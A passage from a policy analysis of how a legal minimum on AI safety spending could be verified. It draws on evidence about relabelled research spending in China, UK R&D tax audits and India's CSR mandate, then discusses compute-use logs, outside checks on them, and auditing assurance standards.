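Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each firm chooses how much real research to do and how much to relabel, given the tax saving and the risk of punishment. They fitted it to the large firms, which do most of the research. Among firms that responded to the tax cut, an average of 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. The share was 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of these firms and 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. In the model, a small overstatement cost a firm little, but the cost rose steeply as the overstatement grew.

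The same firms also increased their real research by a median of 16.4 percent, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the growth in reported research was false. Suppose a firm reports 100 units of research spending, relabels the average share, and has the median increase in real research. About 76 units are real, up from 65 before, and 24 are renamed office costs. Relabelling then accounts for 24 of the 35 units added, or about two thirds.

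The estimate that relabelling accounts for two thirds of the increase in reported research is rough, because it combines an average with a median. It is also far higher than the 30 percent that Chen, Liu and colleagues attributed to relabelling in the 2019 revision of their 2018 working paper. The published paper gives only relabelling's share of all reported research, 24.2 percent, which is the safer figure to use.

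If the example developer closed its whole gap by relabelling, $200 million of its reported $1,000 million would be false. That 20 percent share is slightly below the Chinese average, so the example is plausible.

Part of the drop in administrative costs may reflect a real shift of money into research, or research costs that firms had previously failed to count, rather than relabelling. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, most of their estimates barely changed. They also warn that the drop doesn't cleanly measure the programme's effect, because firms chose whether to join. Accountants can usually tell administrative costs from research costs, but safety and capability research are much harder to tell apart, which probably makes relabelling easier for an AI developer.

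Later work is consistent with this finding but doesn't repeat the measurement. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of the recognition of high-tech enterprise on R&D disclosure*, found that genuine high-tech firms in China disclose more detail about their research, while "pseudo-high-tech" firms inflate theirs by manipulating accounting items and business activities. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tax incentives and upward R&D manipulation*, studied similar behaviour under a different Chinese policy, a tax deduction for research.

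#### Bigger rewards and fewer firms

In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that a bigger reward increases both real research and relabelling. With the threshold at 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. A safety law with very heavy penalties for falling below the floor could have a similar effect, unless the penalties for false reporting rose as well.

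They also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary research tax credit where relabelling is common. Any firm can claim a credit, so inspectors have to spread their attention thinly. A threshold attracts fewer firms, so inspectors can examine each one more closely. This is encouraging for a safety floor, which might cover only a handful of developers.

### Random checks in Britain

Most of Britain's research tax relief doesn't require a company to spend a set share of its spending on research, although one scheme for loss-making small companies does. Under the other schemes, companies gain a little for each pound of research they claim, so the records mostly show how often companies misclassify spending when they have no threshold to reach. HMRC reports error and fraud together, from innocent mistakes to deliberate lies, so its figures cover more than relabelling, though a common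 error is to claim for spending that was not part of any qualifying research.

For years HMRC underestimated error and fraud in claims for R&D tax relief. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error in R&D tax* (2023) reports that HMRC first put the rate in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies at 5.5 percent for 2020–21, then raised it to 24.4 percent after investigating a random sample of claims.

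In a second round of random checks, on claims from 2021–22, HMRC found that 49 percent of small companies' claims were correct, 21 percent included some real research but asked for too much, and 30 percent contained no qualifying research. Yet officials saw signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of cases, which made up only about 5 percent of the money claimed. If that is right, most false labels came from carelessness, bad advice or misunderstanding, and a law that punished only deliberate relabelling would miss much of the inaccurate reporting.

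The errors were concentrated among inexperienced claimants and in trades that do little research. First-time claimants got 64 percent of the value of their claims wrong, against 21 percent for the rest. Companies in hotels and catering got 91 percent wrong, compared with 15 percent in manufacturing. Larger claims were more reliable, but 12 percent of the value was still wrong when companies claimed for more than £1 million of research.

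The third round is the latest for which full results exist. The National Audit Office, the government's auditor, describes the method in its report in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). HMRC drew a random sample of 350 small-business claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024. It grouped claims by value and sampled proportionally more of the high-value ones, where earlier rounds had found more error. When it made its estimate, it had finished 334 investigations and found something wrong in 109, about a third. For the 16 unfinished cases, it used the caseworkers' view of the likely outcome. It then raised the total to allow for errors its staff had probably missed.

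Experienced caseworkers did desk reviews of 106 claims from large businesses. HMRC had previously relied on assumptions for this group, and the reviews raised its estimate from 0.8 to 1.3 percent.

| Year | Small-company schemes | Expenditure credit, open to large companies | All research relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
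| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 2024–25 (projected) | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 2025–26 (projected) | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The overall rate has fallen by more than two thirds since its peak, and the estimated amount for 2025–26 is £475 million. The last two rows are projections from the third round, and the schemes changed in 2024, so HMRC calls the newest figure illustrative. Even the 2023–24 estimate ranges from 3.8 to 11.1 percent.

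The large drop in 2022–23 came before most of HMRC's new controls took effect. HMRC increased its compliance staff for research relief from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500 by October 2024, and the share of claims it checked rose from 10 percent in 2022–23 to 17 percent in 2023–24. From August 2023, companies had to describe their projects and name a responsible officer. Rules that took effect between November 2023 and April 2024 stopped most advisers from receiving their clients' payments directly, an arrangement found in more than 90 percent of claims with signs of fraud. HMRC believes the project descriptions helped, but so many controls overlapped that their separate effects are hard to measure.

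Some of the improvement came from companies that stopped claiming. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23, with the sharpest falls in value among small claims and in sectors such as hospitality and the arts. Figures under a safety floor can't improve this way, because a developer near the floor is not free to withdraw.

AI developers are more like the large businesses, whose error rate is only 1.3 percent, than like a restaurant claiming for recipes. But that rate probably understates the error to expect from a company just below a floor, because such a company has more to gain from overclaiming than a tax claimant does.

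### India's 2 percent rule

Since April 2014, India has required large companies to spend 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes that fall under a list in the law, or publicly explain why they did not. *The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms*, a scholarly chapter, describes the rule as one of the first of its kind in the world, and perhaps the first. It applies to companies with a net profit of at least 50 million rupees, a net worth of at least 5 billion or a turnover of at least 10 billion. Parliament later added stronger penalties.

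This rule is based on profit, so it would be useless for many AI developers, because a company that loses money would owe nothing. India's experience is more helpful as evidence of how companies respond when the law requires them to spend a set share.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared companies that the rule affected with companies it did not. Companies that had been spending less than 2 percent spent more after the law took effect, but large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent cut back. The minimum seems to have become a target. In Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?*, one senior executive says that giving used to build the company's reputation and is now "just about legal compliance". A safety spending minimum could likewise lead a developer that already spends 15 percent on safety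 to cut back when it sees rivals praised for reaching 10.

Some companies close to the profit threshold avoided the duty altogether by manipulating their reported profits to stay just below it, according to a study described in India Water Portal's *Innovation in the face of CSR compliance*. In the Chinese case, by contrast, firms wanted to be above the threshold. An AI law that covered only developers above a certain size would give companies near that size a similar reason to look smaller.

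The money seems to have done some good. *Beyond disclosure* (2026), a study in an accounting journal, found that Indian companies' environmental and social ratings improved compared with those of similar companies abroad, and that measures such as waste and resource use also improved. However, the gains occurred only in companies that raised their spending substantially and set up independent, expert committees to oversee it, so reaching the legal percentage was not enough.

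#### Closing the list

An Indian company could try to meet the 2 percent social spending requirement by calling ordinary business a social cause. An earlier text of the government's rules, reproduced by ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants, shows that they already excluded anything a company does in the normal course of its business before a major revision in 2021. In 2018 the government also changed the wording so that spending had to relate to the "areas or subjects" named in the list of approved causes.

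The 2021 revision kept the exclusion but made an exception for the pandemic. According to *February Company Law Corner*, from the institute of company secretaries (ICSI), a company whose normal business was developing drugs, vaccines or medical devices could count research on COVID-19 products for three financial years. To qualify, it had to work with a research institution named in the law and disclose the details separately in its annual report.

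A safety law could not copy the general exclusion word for word. Testing and training models is an AI developer's normal business, so the rule would disqualify nearly all of its safety work, including work that no customer would pay for. The pandemic exception is a better template. The research lawmakers wanted was plainly also good for business, so they required an outside partner and a public account of the work instead of asking inspectors to judge the company's motives. A legislature could treat mixed-purpose safety research the same way.

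Certification mostly covers where the money went. TaxGuru, a professional site, explains that under the 2021 rules a company's chief financial officer must certify that the company used the funds in line with its policy. Outside organisations that carry out the projects must obtain a government registration number, using a form that an accountant or company secretary certifies. ICAI's *Handbook on Certification of Form CSR-1* (2021) explains how to certify that form and refers accountants to the law and official circulars for what counts as a social activity.

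These checks make it harder to pay a charity that does not exist. They are less useful against relabelling, because a finance chief can truthfully certify that $200 million went to a project the board approved as safety research, even if the project had a different name the year before.

### Have AI companies done it?

Nobody has observed an AI company relabelling work to meet a legal safety floor, because no such floor is known to exist. Relabelling of this kind is a prediction based on the incentive and on what companies did in other fields. Developers may already stretch the word "safety" in figures they publish voluntarily, but outsiders generally lack the records to check. Anthropic said that its estimate of 6 percent left out work that served both safety and capability. A company that needed to reach 10 percent would have a strong reason to include that work.

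If relabelling did begin, the Chinese method would be of little use for finding it. Chen and colleagues could detect a drop in administrative costs at the threshold because they had thousands of firms on either side of it. Five developers are too few to give a smooth curve for comparison. All five might report 10.1 percent, but so would companies that honestly spent only what the mandate required.

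To detect relabelling, a regulator would have to look inside each company. A fall in capability spending that matches the rise in safety spending isn't proof by itself, since a real shift would look the same. A project that moved into the safety budget with a new title but the same staff, code and goals would be much more suspicious.

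## Compute-use logs as evidence

An inspector looking for a project that changed budgets but kept its staff and code needs to know who ran what on the company's chips. A compute log, which is a database with an entry for every computing job, can show this. Two proposals would make such a log the basis of a public report. Lifland argued for Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures in early November 2026, and Dean and Larsen set out a procedure a week later. A company would log its jobs, convert them to a common unit, classify them, estimate idle time and publish the result, and a third party would verify it.

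Both proposals are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, which mainly requires measuring capability research. Enforcing a safety floor would mean using the same log to measure safety work, a much smaller category in which small errors matter more.

### What each entry records

Every entry gives the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours used. The rest depends on the kind of job. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies count the text a model reads and writes.)

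| Kind of job | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, usually the conversation | Whether it feeds into training |
| AI used inside the company | Access key | Model, number of tokens, usually the conversation | Whether it feeds into training, and research jobs it launched |
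| Monitoring | Owner | Model, number of tokens, usually the conversation | The jobs it monitors |

The largest job in Dean and Larsen's example log is 96,000 GPU-hours of research, listed with an engineer's name, a training script and a web dataset. Another entry shows a misuse classifier checking 41 million tokens, the same number as in one customer entry. An auditor can use such links to check whether the log is consistent. If a monitoring job refers to customer traffic that has no entry, the log is incomplete.

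A compute log also needs a definition of "use". If a team reserves 1,000 GPUs for a day but its program runs for only half that time, the log could record 24,000 GPU-hours of reserved time or 12,000 of running time. Either figure is defensible, but a company that counted reserved time for safety jobs and running time for everything else would inflate its safety share.

### From jobs to a percentage

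The company first converts all its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-hours, but no single conversion ratio is correct. A new chip might do arithmetic four times as fast as an H100 but move data in and out of memory only twice as fast, and some jobs depend more on arithmetic than others.

Suppose the safety team uses 10 million H100-hours and everyone else uses 30 million hours on the new chip. If each new-chip hour counts as two H100-hours, safety's share is 10 ÷ 70, or 14.3 percent. If it counts as four, the share is 10 ÷ 130, or 7.7 percent. Publishing the conversion ratios lets outsiders redo the calculation. If the law sets a minimum share, the regulator should probably also fix the ratios before the year begins, because a company could otherwise choose ones that help it comply.

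The company then classifies the jobs, using a mixture of AI and human judgement. Honest mistakes at this stage can inflate the reported size of a small category. The example developer uses $500 million of compute for safety and $6,500 million for everything else, so its true safety share is 7.1 percent. Suppose an AI classifier misses 5 percent of the safety compute and wrongly labels 4 percent of the rest as safety. The company would report 475 + 260 = $735 million, or 10.5 percent, and pass a 10 percent floor. The false positives outweigh the misses because there is much more non-safety compute to mislabel.

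An auditor can correct for this by having people check a random sample of the labels:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

In the example, this gives (0.105 − 0.04) ÷ 0.91, or 7.1 percent again. The correction is only as accurate as the human labels, and people also disagree about how to label mixed-purpose work.

Idle time comes last. Over any period, the following should hold:

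installed chips × hours in the period = hours logged for jobs + idle hours

A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its logged jobs add up to 31.2 million, about 7 percent is left over. But a company that calculates idle time by subtraction will report any job missing from the log as idle time. It therefore needs to measure idle time separately, for instance from the chips' own activity records.

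The full disclosures for Dean and Larsen's made-up company show how it might divide its compute today and after a slowdown.

| Use of compute | Today | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

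### Thirty projects

Along with the percentages, the company would publish its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random with odds weighted by compute use.

A sample of 30 projects is likely to reveal widespread mislabelling. If 10 percent of the compute in this category belongs elsewhere, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If 2 percent belongs elsewhere, the chance is about 45 percent. The example developer would need to mislabel $200 million to report $700 million of safety compute, so about nine of the 30 sampled projects would be mislabelled.

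The sample is much less useful for measuring the error. If three of the 30 projects are mislabelled, the true share of mislabelled compute could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. Estimating that share to within three percentage points would take about 400 projects, which is more than many safety teams have, so the auditor would have to sample individual jobs instead. The auditor should also draw the sample, and the project descriptions need enough detail for readers to recognise a capability project.

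Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosure where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that California's S.B. 53 already requires and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false figure would have the company check its log carefully. These checks could help with a problem they raise, that employees might falsify records without the leadership's knowledge.

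### How large is a 6 percent error?

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has measured such an error rate in a working audit.

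The 6 percent figure is hard to apply to a floor without knowing what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen are trying to limit hidden capability work, so the most likely reading is that capability research could use 6 percent more of the company's total compute than the company reported. Other readings give very different amounts. The table applies three of them to the example developer, which is $200 million short of a 10 percent floor on compute.

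| 6 percent of | Possible error (million dollars) | Compared with the $200 million gap |
|---|---|---|
| All compute (7,000) | 420 | More than twice the gap |
| Compute outside safety (6,500) | 390 | Almost twice the gap |
| Safety compute reported at the floor (700) | 42 | About a fifth of the gap |

On the first reading, the scheme could verify a large slowdown but not a small safety minimum. In Dean and Larsen's example, the slowdown cuts capability compute from 66 to 20 percent of the total, including the traffic used for training. If the true figure were 26 percent, the company would still have cut it by about three fifths. But that 6-point error is larger than AI Futures Project's initial 5 percent safety minimum, and about a quarter of its eventual 25 percent. It also equals the entire share of research compute that Anthropic attributed to safety in its one-week estimate. Even for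 a slowdown, the error matters more if the limit is tight. Dean and Larsen also estimate the effects of a 15 percent cap on capability compute, under which a company could be using 21 percent with the same error.

A floor is easier to verify than a cap in one respect, because the auditor can concentrate on the jobs the company claims were for safety. To verify a cap, the auditor has to show that no capability work is going on outside the reported amount. Under a floor, the example developer's auditor would examine the $700 million of claimed safety compute closely and check the other $6,300 million mainly to confirm the total.

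A floor is also less sensitive to missing compute. The example developer would have to omit $2,000 million, more than a quarter of its compute, for its $500 million of safety compute to reach 10 percent of the total. It could also reach 10 percent by mislabelling $200 million of other compute as safety compute. Auditors of a floor should therefore spend more time checking labels than looking for hidden chips, whereas auditing a slowdown requires a great deal of both.

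Dean and Larsen's estimate wouldn't cover every error that matters to a floor, either. If a company reported the cost of serving customers as safety research, its capability share would still be correct, so an audit designed to find hidden capability work could miss the mistake.

### Checking the log against other records

Lifland divides verification into two tasks. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company is not using compute they cannot see. The company's own log is the starting point for the first task but is of little help with the second, which requires records that the people who keep the log do not control.

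| Kind of misreporting | Check |
|---|---|
| Compute missing from the log | Compare the total with chip inventories, leases, cloud bills and power use |
| Work that others do on the company's behalf | Review supplier contracts and payments, and require an explicit statement in the disclosure |
| Working chips reported as idle | Compare power use and the chips' activity records with the log |
| Jobs in the wrong category | Read the code and results of a random sample, and interview the people who ran the jobs |
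| Entries changed after the event | Compare the log with dated copies that the auditor holds |

An auditor could check the log against the electricity meter, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. Suppose a busy chip and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt and an idle chip draws 0.2. Over two weeks, the data centre should have used about 31.7 million kilowatt-hours if 7 percent of the 100,000 chips were idle, and about 28.2 million if 20 percent were. Real chips vary more than this, but an auditor could still ask about a gap of that size.

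Cloud bills are probably the best evidence for rented chips, because the provider issues them and wants to be paid for every hour. For chips the company owns, the auditor can start from purchase invoices and visit the sites. Sales records alone may not show where chips ended up. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. A regulator could check a developer's inventory with location verification, a group of methods the article discusses for finding out where a chip is. However, a company that wants to deduct its chips from its taxes already has a reason to record them.

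Interviews are the main check on project labels. An engineer can tell an auditor that a "safety" project is last year's coding project with a new name, which an electricity meter can't show. AI Futures Project suggests that, for its own rule on serving customers, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the company with a privileged employee's access.

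### What outsiders can measure

Researchers have also looked for ways to check computing work without relying on the company's account. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. An inspector would later examine a sample of the chips, and the developer would have to produce records of a training run that led to those fingerprints. The inspector could test the records by rerunning parts of the training. Shavit wanted to catch large training runs that broke an agreed rule, so the method also requires a reliable count of the chips.

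In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already have most of the information needed to establish how much computing a customer's job used and what type of job it was, such as large-scale training or inference. Providers can learn this without reading the customer's code or data.

Developers might split or modify jobs to avoid rules that depend on job size. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) derives a method of detecting this from assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. The problem is less serious for a safety ratio than for a rule on large training runs, because the ratio adds up all the jobs, so ten small jobs count the same as one job ten times the size.

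Later methods look more closely at individual jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current that a chip draws matches the work its operator declared. The check compares the current with a reference, and the paper also tests what happens when that reference is incomplete or corrupt. An auditor would also be concerned about the reference's reliability, since a company that supplied its own references would partly be checking itself.

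Another approach is to monitor what leaves the computers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system that routes all traffic to and from a group of isolated computers through a device the verifier controls. The device records cryptographic commitments, which fix the content of the encrypted traffic without revealing it. The verifier periodically picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. The better the prediction, the less information the output could carry from an undeclared job.

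The log entries for customer use need a different check, because customers normally have to trust the provider's token count. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using cryptographic methods to audit a small fraction of requests, which can reveal whether a provider overbilled for tokens or secretly substituted another model. The auditor needs neither special hardware nor access to the model's internals. Under a safety ratio, this could help confirm how much of a company's inference served customers.

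The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people can verify now or will be able to verify soon. That seems right for the amount. For allocation, it depends on how finely the law divides compute, because outside measurements are much better at separating training from inference than safety research from capability research. Two teams that train the same model with the same code should draw roughly the same current and produce similar network traffic, whatever the purpose of their research.

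The more advanced methods may not be available in time for a first safety law. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for policing an international pause are not ready to deploy, so governments would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

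But much of this research addresses rival states that might tamper with the hardware. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can demand records, question staff and prosecute people who lie. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country. For greater confidence, it would add software checks, such as having a protected part of the chip sign a statement of which program the chip ran. Companies would find these checks hard to defeat without physically tampering with their own data centres.

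### What a log can't settle

A reliable log shows how much computing a job used, when it ran, on which chips, under whose name, and whether it trained a model or ran one. It does not show why the company ran the job or whether the work helped anyone.

Suppose a safety researcher trains a small model to lie to test a lie detector, and an engineer on another team uses the same script and data to try out a cheaper training method. Their log entries could be identical apart from the names and times. An auditor who classified the runs by their owners' teams would in effect be applying the organisation test, with all its weaknesses. Mixed-purpose work would remain hard to classify even with perfect records.

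The links between entries are more informative than the labels because they show what happened to the results. If the output of a supposed safety experiment went into a product's training run a week later, an auditor can ask whether the experiment was really safety work. If the output was first used that way a year later, the experiment would keep its original classification under the statisticians' principle on reworked results. A log has to keep these links for several years so that auditors can check such cases.

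Dean and Larsen's fields for a research job include its owner, code and data, but no project number or statement of its aim. A safety law should require both for large jobs. An auditor could then trace a job to its dated research plan, the kind of record that persuaded judges in the tax cases, and check whether the team ran the experiments it had proposed. It would be suspicious if a plan for $50 million of interpretability experiments led to only $5 million of computing, or if a plan for $5 million led to $50 million.

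AI agents may make purpose easier to establish. When an agent launches a research job, the log links the job to the agent, and usually to a transcript containing its instructions. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems' extensive records make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. An agent needs instructions, which will often mention the goal, whereas a human researcher can start an experiment after an unrecorded conversation. The instructions are still not conclusive, because a manager who knows that auditors will read them can word them accordingly.

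Nor can a log show that safety research was worth doing, since pointless reruns of old tests would produce accurate entries too.

### Trade secrets and customers' conversations

A complete log would be one of the most sensitive documents a developer has. A rival could learn from it which datasets the company uses, how large its next model is and which experiments it chose to repeat. The public would therefore see only the percentages, the methods and the project descriptions, while the auditor would see the log entries. Anthropic plans to give its embedded outside evaluators roughly this level of access, with data comparable to what its internal risk-assessment teams have.

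Even the percentages may be commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for compute distribution and similar measures, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Totals would show trends, but the public couldn't use them to check whether each company meets a required minimum. If five companies of equal size devote 15, 12, 11, 10 and 4 percent of their compute to safety, the average is 10.4 percent, and outsiders can't tell that one company devotes only 4 percent. A regulator would need the individual figures. Lifland regards public disclosure as desirable but less essential than verification, so a law could first require confidential reports to the regulator and later require each company's share to be published.

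Customers have a stronger claim to privacy than the company does, because they have no part in the dispute. Some customers have agreements that prevent the developer from retaining their conversations. For those customers, Dean and Larsen's log would keep the access key, the model and the number of tokens, but no transcript. The missing transcripts should matter little for a safety ratio, since an auditor can usually confirm from the account and the bill that a customer exists and pays. The auditor would need to look further if the customer is an affiliate or research partner of the company.

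Where a company does keep transcripts, human auditors should rarely need to read them. AI Futures Project points out that AI systems could do some of the auditing, because their operators can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. An AI auditor could read 10,000 conversations and report only how many belonged in another category. The company and the regulator would both have to trust the model, which is awkward if the audited company built it.

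Monitoring the network directly would raise the same privacy problem on a larger scale, since customers' conversations pass through it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes sending data from network taps to a closed environment that can release only a disclosure in a format agreed by both sides. The two sides would trust its results because separate equipment repeats the calculations and both sides can physically watch over the site.

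The choice of format determines what a regulator can learn. The online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, expects that checking only broad totals, such as the split between training and inference, would not be enough. A safety regulator would need even finer categories and would have to specify them before the system started running. If it asked only for "research" and "customers", it would not learn the safety share, even if the closed environment protected everyone's secrets perfectly.

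## What an auditor can attest: criteria, assurance levels and materiality

Few people will see a developer's compute log or project files. Regulators, investors and voters will see one figure, such as 10 percent, and a signed statement from an outside auditor that the figure is right. Accountants call the work behind such a statement an assurance engagement, and they have rules about when they may accept one and what they may write in their report.

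The international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on almost anything except past financial statements, including whether a company has complied with a law. The United States has two sets of rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, uses an older text, *AT Section 101*. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the other set, and based its main sections on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The differences between these standards matter little for a safety ratio.

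### The parts of an engagement

An engagement needs a responsible party, here the developer; an auditor; and users of the result, here the regulator and perhaps the public. The auditor also needs criteria, the written benchmarks that define what counts as safety, what belongs in the total and how to divide shared costs. Applying the criteria to a year's spending produces the reported ratio. The auditor then gathers evidence and writes a conclusion on whether the ratio follows the criteria closely enough.

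MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, explains that under the AICPA's section 205 the company measures the subject matter and the accountant gives an opinion on the outcome, while under section 206 the accountant does the measuring. The first arrangement seems better for a spending floor, because the company has the records and should answer for the number. Under the PCAOB text, a company must not base its statement solely on the auditor's procedures, so a developer would have to classify its own projects before anyone checked them.

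The same text presumes that evidence from independent outsiders is stronger than evidence from inside the company, and that what auditors see or calculate for themselves is stronger than what they learn indirectly. The evidence for the denominator is therefore relatively strong, since cloud providers' invoices and bank records come from outside, while evidence about a project's purpose comes almost entirely from the company's own plans, code and staff. An auditor of the example developer will usually be surer of the $10,000 million total than of the $1,000 million the company says it spent on safety.

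### Three kinds of report

| Engagement | What the auditor does | What the report might say |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance (in the US, an examination) | Tests records and controls until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low | "In our opinion, the developer has complied, in all material respects, with the spending law." |
| Limited assurance (in the US, a review) | Mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer has not complied, in all material respects, with the spending law." |
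| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out a list of checks and reports the results | "We checked the 30 largest projects. In 28 the research plan was older than the work. In two we found no plan." |

Reasonable assurance is the highest level an auditor can give, but it falls short of certainty because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB considers that the level of assurance can't ordinarily be expressed as a number.

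The second report uses a double negative because limited assurance rests on less work. The auditor may examine fewer items, use quarterly instead of monthly data, and settle an odd fluctuation by asking about it and considering the answer. The report has to state that the assurance is substantially lower. Limited assurance is poorly suited to detecting relabelling. The auditor must investigate further if something looks wrong, but a renamed project leaves the totals consistent, and the people who would answer the auditor's questions may be the ones who renamed it.

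A floor should therefore require reasonable assurance on the safety figure, at least eventually. An auditor can give different levels of assurance on different parts of a report, so a legislature could ask for reasonable assurance on total spending from the first year and limited assurance on the safety share until companies have better records.

The third kind of report, on agreed-upon procedures, contains no conclusion. Regulators and funding bodies often ask for these reports, as IAASB notes, and then decide for themselves what the findings mean. That could work well for a regulator that employs AI researchers and needs accountants only to pull files and trace invoices. The drawback is that the client and the auditor agree on the checks in advance. In an assurance engagement, the auditor chooses the procedures and has to add more if the evidence differs from what the plan assumed.

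### Can anyone attest "safety"?

There is an argument that a ratio law without detailed definitions would defeat itself, because nobody could attest the ratio. An auditor may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, and the word "safety" is not a suitable criterion without detailed rules for applying it.

Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The PCAOB's list is shorter but similar. If the criteria don't meet these requirements and can't be fixed, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires them to accept it. In that case the auditor may go ahead, but can't describe the result as an engagement under ISAE 3000.

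The exception matters because a ratio law would presumably make the audit compulsory. Developers would still file audit reports that might look much like any others, but the reports would lack the reference to a standard that readers use to identify what kind of work the auditor did.

Auditors presume that criteria in a law are suitable, but only if nothing indicates otherwise, and ISAE 3000 rules out vague descriptions. "Reliable" criteria are ones that let different auditors measure the same thing with reasonably consistent results. If the only criterion is the word "safety", one auditor could honestly put the example developer's ratio at 5 percent and another at 20. Under the PCAOB text, accountants should not take an engagement when the criteria are too subjective or vague for consistent measurement. Limited assurance doesn't solve this, because both standards apply the same test of suitability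 at both levels of assurance.

The premises mostly hold, but the rulebook doesn't have to be in the statute. An agency could write it, or a body of experts that consults the public. The accounting profession is already offering criteria to regulators in another field. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has urged regulators to use its criteria for stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) in writing rules under the GENIUS Act. An auditor can also limit the attestation to the part of a subject that has suitable criteria, such as total spending, if the report makes clear that it leaves out the rest.

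Auditors can work with rules that leave some room for judgement. The PCAOB accepts that competent accountants will sometimes reach different conclusions. The effect on a ratio depends on how much money they disagree about. Two teams could classify 99 of the example developer's 100 projects identically and still report ratios 12 percentage points apart if they disagreed about the remaining project, RLHF.

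Before the law took effect, a regulator could cheaply test whether auditors apply the law's definitions consistently by giving several audit firms the same set of projects and comparing their ratios. The drafters could then rewrite first the definitions that caused the most disagreement, weighted by project cost.

The suitability rules exclude vague definitions much more reliably than generous ones. A rule that counts all RLHF as safety spending is clear enough for any competent auditor to apply. If the developer had written that rule for itself, an auditor might refuse it, because criteria must be neutral and ISAE 3000 does not allow specially designed criteria that would mislead readers. If a legislature had enacted it, the auditor would almost certainly accept it and could truthfully attest to a 20 percent safety share.

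### The precedent of sustainability reports

Auditors already attest to figures of this kind. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* cites an analysis of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Of those that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73 percent obtained outside assurance on at least part of it. If accountants can attest to a company's environmental and social record, they could plausibly do the same for AI safety.

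Auditors of sustainability reports now have a dedicated international standard, ISSA 5000. According to IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), the board issued it in November 2024, and it takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year starts in January, the first report covered will be the one for 2027, normally published in 2028. Auditors may use the standard sooner, but as of December 2026 a safety regulator has very little experience with it to learn from. The AICPA's own proposed sections on sustainability, which draw partly on ISSA 5000, would not apply until June 2029.

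The new standard also sets out only how to check a sustainability report and leaves what the report should contain to a separate framework. ECIIA, a European body for internal auditors, describes it as "framework-neutral". In the European Union that framework is the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, as IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025) explains. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, has issued guidance, *SAAEPS 1*, to help auditors decide whether the criteria are suitable before they accept a sustainability job. The precedent therefore supports at least the weaker form of the argument it was supposed to refute, which is that someone has to write the definitions first.

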